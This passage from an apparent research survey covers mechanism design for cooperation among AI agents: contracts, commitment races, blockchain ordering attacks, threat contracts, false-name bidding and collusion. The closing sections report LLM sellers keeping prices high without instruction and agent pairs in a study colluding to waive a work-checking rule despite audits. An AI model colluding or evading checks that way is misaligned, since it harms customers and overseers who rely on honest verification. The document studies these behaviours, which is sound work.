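Some later experiments relax the assumptions. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can produce one of three goods but benefits only from the other two, so it has to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 hostile agents and compared eight conditions, including reputation, contracts, mediators and fines, and found that mediators did best.

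They then used language models as attackers and improved the attackers' instructions over six versions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade never collapsed. This is better evidence of resistance to attack than *CoopEval* provides, although enforcement was still perfect because the simulation carried out the mediator's decisions. The comparison may also have put reputation at a disadvantage. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each defection reduced the score by only a tenth, so a newcomer that cheated three times in a row still had a score of 0.73.

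Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied agreements that need interpreting. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, paying for each step with a chip of the same colour. Each had plenty of one colour and none of the colour the other held, so each often needed the other to pay for a step. An agent could break an ordinary promise to pay, but the two could also negotiate a contract first. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data that a program enforced. In another, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

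Contracts could improve on ordinary trading. The models did poorly on boards where only one of them needed help, and one type of contract addressed this by letting that model promise part of its final score to the other. The judge was highly accurate, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a particular square, which is much easier than deciding whether a translation is good enough.

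Enforceable contracts can still fail if the parties can renegotiate them. Suppose the translation agent spends 3 dollars on a specialist glossary. If the glossary is useful only for the research group's reports, the group can then demand a lower price for the translations. An agent that expects this will not buy the glossary, even if both sides would gain from it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) repeated a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with two frontier models in place of people. An option contract, which gives one party the right to trade later on agreed terms, did not solve the problem when the parties could renegotiate it. The models' investments were closer than people's had been to what theory predicts for selfish parties.

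The same paper describes two other experiments from 2026 in which conditions were less certain. Sajja and colleagues had models write supply contracts in ordinary language, and found both efficient agreements and opportunistic breaches. Liang and Xu gave one side private information about demand, so payoffs were no longer common knowledge. The agents still reached agreement in most negotiations, but took longer than theory predicts.

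## How binding commitments and cooperation can do harm

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* reports that buyer agents would pay at most 1,000 dollars for a unit worth 22,000 once the seller had invested, and that sellers invested only under a contract that ruled out renegotiation. Here a binding contract protects the seller, the weaker side, because the buyer cannot go back on the terms. But binding terms can be unfair, and an agent that binds itself before the other side has agreed to anything can set them alone.

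### The advantage of committing first

Suppose two agents can share 10 dollars if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. The first agent deploys an unalterable smart contract that accepts no less than 9.99 dollars on its behalf. If the second agent cares only about its own payoff, it takes the remaining cent, because the alternative is nothing. Without the contract, it could have held out for 5 dollars, knowing that the first agent would rather accept that than get nothing.

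The second agent could have prevented this by binding itself first to refuse anything below 5 dollars, so both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents which choose actions only by their consequences can get caught in such races. Such an agent takes the cent even if somebody else's malice caused its poor options.

If two agents dividing 10 dollars bind themselves to incompatible demands at the same moment, the money is lost. Suppose each agent can either bind itself to demanding 9.99 dollars or stay flexible, and two flexible agents split the money equally. If the other agent binds itself with probability *p*, an agent gets an average of 9.99(1 − *p*) dollars by binding itself and 0.01*p* + 5(1 − *p*) dollars by staying flexible. These are equal when *p* is 0.998. In the equilibrium where both agents bind themselves with this probability,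 their demands clash 99.6% of the time, and each agent can expect about 2 cents. There are also equilibria in which only one agent binds itself, but the two would have to agree on which.

More modest demands do less damage. If each agent can bind itself only to 6 dollars, the same calculation gives *p* = 0.2, a clash 4% of the time and an average of 4.80 dollars each. But *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) shows why agents that meet only once have no reason to be modest. Binding yourself to less than you would get by staying flexible is pointless, so each side locks in only demands above its default share. Any two such demands clash, whatever their size, so a player may as well demand everything. In Pei's model, fair demands become possible when players bargain repeatedly and each agreement sets the default for the next one. If players are patient and the cost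 of committing is low, there are equilibria in which both demand half almost every time.

Agents could also be allowed to withdraw demands that turn out to conflict. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because an agent known to back down encourages others to make high demands. It instead promotes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies joint commitments of this type, which replace the original game with one that has the same structure but better payoffs, so the players don't need to agree beforehand on what is fair.

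A safety net that softens clashes between agents works only if they keep bargaining as if a clash were still as bad as before. Suppose two agents that both demand 6 dollars now get 4.50 each instead of nothing. Each agent then earns more by binding itself to that demand than by staying flexible, whatever the other does. Both therefore always bind themselves and get 4.50, less than the 4.80 they averaged without the safety net. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage higher demands, and considers the exact form of that condition an open question.

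### Operators who see commitments before they take effect

On a blockchain, an agent can lose the advantage of moving first to whoever arranges the transactions. Pending transactions usually wait in public view until an operator puts them into the next block, in an order the operator chooses. If a contract will award a translation job to the lowest bidder and an agent bids 10 dollars, the operator can read that bid and insert its own bid of 9.99 before the auction closes. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an operator working for the seller can insert a false bid just below the highest one. If the real bids are 10 and 6 dollars, a false bid of 9.99 raises the winner's payment from 6 dollars to 9.99.

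Researchers call such profits maximal extractable value (MEV). In 2023, Sun and colleagues used them to argue that designs for cooperative AI placed too much trust in the party that carries out commitments. Some learning methods, for example, need to know the other agent's internal parameters. An agent that wants to keep these secret may have a mediator vouch for them, but the mediator can take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent could prove it. Sun and colleagues also pointed to earlier experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts that gave one side nearly all the gains from cooperation. They expected agents to compete to be the favored side, if necessary by flooding the network so that the mediator never saw anyone else's commitment.

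Experiments since then have tested lopsided contracts with language models. In *CoopEval*, one model gained at the others' expense even though a contract needed every player's signature. Unanimity guarantees only that players expect to do no worse than without the contract. An agent that would otherwise get 1 point has reason to sign a contract that gives it 1.01. The hold-up results suggest that newer models will exploit such an advantage when they have it.

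Some ordering attacks have a simple defence, such as ERC-8183's check for last-minute price rises. Bidders can also seal their bids by publishing a hash and revealing the bid after the deadline. This prevents an operator from reading a bid in time to undercut it, though the operator may still leave the bid out. Sealing requires a second transaction, and the auction also needs deposits to discourage bidders from refusing to reveal their bids when they dislike how the auction is going.

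If both agents seal their demands and reveal them together, neither can exploit the other by going first, but their demands can again clash. Sealing also prevents an agent from making its own commitment depend on the other's terms, because it cannot read them yet.

### Contracts that carry out threats

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a player's decision to give up some of its own later moves, which can make a threat credible. In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), one player can give a coin to another, who can then destroy them both. Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin because the other player would never carry out the threat. If that player deploys a contract that automatically destroys both unless the coin arrives, the owner hands it over. Deploying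 first never leaves a player worse off, since the player can deploy a contract that commits it to nothing.

Contracts can also react to other contracts. The player who deploys first can then dictate which contract the next player deploys, as long as it can threaten an outcome that the next player likes even less.

Landis and Schwartzbach find such an attack on an escrow design published by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari. The seller publishes a hash of a digital item, and both sides post deposits. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the escrow contract hashes the delivered file and compares the two hashes. A buyer that disputes a correct delivery loses its deposit. Suppose the translation agent is the seller and deploys a contract that sends a worthless file unless the client, as buyer, binds itself to dispute even a correct delivery. If the translation is worth 20 dollars to the client, the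 price is 10 and each deposit is 5, a client that obeys gains 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 dollars, and one that refuses gains nothing. The client therefore obeys, although it would have gained 10 dollars from an honest exchange.

The seller earns the same either way, so only a seller that wants to hurt the buyer has a reason to attack. In this simplified version, a deposit above 10 dollars prevents the attack. In the original design, the seller can also submit garbage, which makes the attack work however large the deposit is.

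An alternative design by Schwartzbach discourages sellers from provoking false disputes. An outside judge who is wrong less than half the time settles disputes, and the loser forfeits a deposit. Because the judge sometimes errs, a seller that provokes a false dispute might lose its own money. The drawback is that this design brings back the need for a judge.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if giving players such contracts, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. An attack requires an outcome that the attacker prefers to the equilibrium and a threat that is worse for the victim than obeying. If the equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, no player can gain from an attack. A game that is resilient when a certain number of players have contracts is also resilient when fewer do. A designer can quickly check resilience in two-player games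 where both players see all earlier moves, but the general problem is computationally intractable.

Binding commitments can harm people who are not party to them. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers an auction of two identical items to three bidders, who might, for example, value one item at 6, 8 and 10 dollars. Normally the two highest bidders would each pay just over 6 dollars. Suppose the 10-dollar bidder deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if the others bind themselves to bid even less, and just over 6 dollars otherwise. If they comply, the 10-dollar bidder gets one item for almost nothing and the other two draw lots for the second. The 8-dollar bidder then gains 4 dollars on average instead of 2, and the 6-dollar bidder gains 3 instead of nothing, so both comply. The auctioneer's revenue falls from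 12 dollars to almost zero.

The attack requires bidders to know roughly what the others will pay. It fails if some bidders value the items far more than the rest do, unless the leader buys them off with a free item. In theory, it also works on the auction that Ethereum itself uses to sell space for transactions.

One could limit what contracts may condition on, for instance by barring them from depending on each other. That would stop the auction attack, but it would also rule out the conditional commitments that let programs cooperate in a single encounter. It would not save the coin, because that threat depends on what the owner does and not on any contract the owner deploys. The limit would also be hard to enforce, since a contract can carry out a threat just by checking whether the other side has deployed one exact text.

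### Winning under two names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. It gives the items to the combination of bidders with the highest total bid. Each winner pays the loss it causes the others, which is the most they could have had without it minus what they get with it. A winner's own bid does not set its price, so bidders have no reason to bid anything but their true value, provided that each bids under only one name.

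Suppose a rival bids 10 dollars for two items together and wants neither alone. An attacker values the pair at 8 dollars. If it bids honestly under one name, it loses and the rival pays 8 dollars. To win under one name, it would have to bid more than 10 dollars and would pay 10, a loss of 2 dollars. Instead it registers two names and bids 9 dollars for one item under each, so the two bids total 18 dollars and beat the rival's 10. The first name pays the difference between the 10 dollars of value the others could have had without it, from the rival's bid, and the 9 dollars they get with it, from the second name's bid. That is 1 dollar, and the second name pays the same. The attacker gets the pair for 2 dollars and gains 6, while the items go to the bidder who values them less.

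Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara began studying such false-name bids around 1999. According to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023), Yokoo and co-authors proved that no auction of this kind can be both immune to false names and always efficient. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) illustrates how the attack can backfire. If the rival had bid 15 dollars, each name would have paid 6, and the attacker would have spent 12 dollars on a pair worth 8. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) notes that many reassuring results about such auctions assume that nobody bids above their true value, an assumption this attacker violates.

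According to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, false names are also useless if the other bidders, taken together, value each extra item less the more they already have. The rival in the example doesn't meet this condition, because one item is worthless to it without the other. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, auctions immune to false names in all cases can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value when there are *m* items, which is two thirds for two items and 18% for ten. Selling each item separately prevents bidders from gaining by using false names, but a buyer that needs both items may get only one.

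Votes on contracts are also vulnerable to false names. If the proposal with the most approvals wins, an operator with four names can outvote three honest agents. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna report that, under standard fairness conditions, a voting rule immune to false names must let any single voter adopt a proposal or let any single voter veto it. Requiring every agent's signature gives each agent a veto, so one hostile agent can block a contract that everybody else wants. A fee for each vote is less drastic, but honest voters must pay it too.

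Programs that reward participation give people a reason to register under several names. Suppose $10 is divided equally among all names, three other people register one name each, and a name costs 10 cents. A participant then earns $2.40 after costs with one name, $3.80 with two, and a maximum of about $6.84 with 14. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total as more names join. If names cost nothing, each additional name must cut the payment per name by at least half to keep a second name from being profitable. Four honest participants would then get at most $1.25 each, leaving at least half of the $10 unspent.

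Binding commitments make false names even more useful. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that some games that are safe from ordinary false names stop being safe when a player can commit its false names to act independently. In a standard model of sellers that choose how much to produce, two equal sellers might earn $16 each. If one of them splits into two sellers committed to competing with each other, all three earn $9. The owner of the pair then makes $18, while its rival's profit falls to $9.

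### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Two translation companies cooperate when both keep their prices high, and one defects when it undercuts the other. Suppose both charge 18 dollars for work that costs them 5 and share ten clients equally, so each earns 65 dollars. A company that cuts its price to 17.99 wins all ten clients and earns 129.90. Such competition normally pushes prices down towards 5 dollars. But the companies could each deposit 65 dollars in a smart contract that gives a company's deposit to its rival if the company charges less than 18. Undercutting would no longer pay, and clients would lose most of the benefit of competition. The smart contract would enforce this pact even though a court would refuse to.

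Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as collusion. Their experiments varied how much information eight short programs had about each other. One of the programs was a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. On their transparency scale, 0 means that a program gets no information about its opponent and 1 means that it gets the opponent's exact identity. A second setting, caution, is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

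At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about the opponent's behaviour and 0.07 for information about the opponent's code. These exact figures apply only to the eight hand-written programs in the simulations. The single sharp threshold also depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs, although full cooperation still arose at high transparency under the opposite assumption.

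A designer could try to stop collusion by limiting what agents learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each program can change its action without changing what the other observes, the only equilibria left are those of the ordinary game. In a market, though, the same secrecy would also stop an honest client and provider from relying on each other's code.

Language models can also keep prices high without any contract or shared code. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which models did so without being told to collude, apparently in part because they predicted that rivals would retaliate against price cuts. Small changes to the prompt changed the result considerably.

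How a seller deploys its model also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Models that set a price in every period, after reading the full history of both sides' prices, sustained high prices against each other. When models instead worked from summaries and only periodically chose a probability distribution over prices, prices moved towards the competitive level. In one mixed market, a seller that could not see its rival's prices still learned to price just below the rival's high ones, so hiding price histories does not reliably prevent high prices.

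More competitors may reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion did not last when language models competed against an older type of learning algorithm. But a regulator that relies on the number of sellers has to know that they are separate, and one company may hold several names in an open registry.

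Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities would have to examine how sellers deploy their models, as well as the prompts and the models themselves. Authorities would need access to logs and settings that companies regard as trade secrets, and they would have to check repeatedly because a seller can change its settings overnight.

Catching colluders may not be enough to stop them. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that they accept it only after reading a complete log. The logs were always too large for the channel between the agents, so the rule required them to reject everything, but a reward usually favoured accepting. Once a pair had begun to accept each other's work, Cahyono changed one condition at a time. The three models tested still colluded in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes after being told that the reward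 had stopped. While the reward continued, an audit message that named the violation and imposed a penalty cut collusion from 83% of episodes to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100% to 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 86% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Replacing one of the two agents stopped the collusion only when there was no reward. The newcomer then followed the rule, although its partner kept breaking it. With the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs, and in most runs even when the newcomer was a different model. Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion every time if the reward had stopped, but when it continued, collusion formed again within five episodes in 21 of 45 runs. In a market, wiping memories would also erase the experience that repeated cooperation depends on.

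Cahyono removed the cause of the collusion by letting complete logs through the channel. This worked immediately, and agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. These agents had been waiving a rule they could not satisfy, which is less serious than price fixing and easier to stop. Price cartels form because high prices are profitable, and no change to a communication channel removes that profit.
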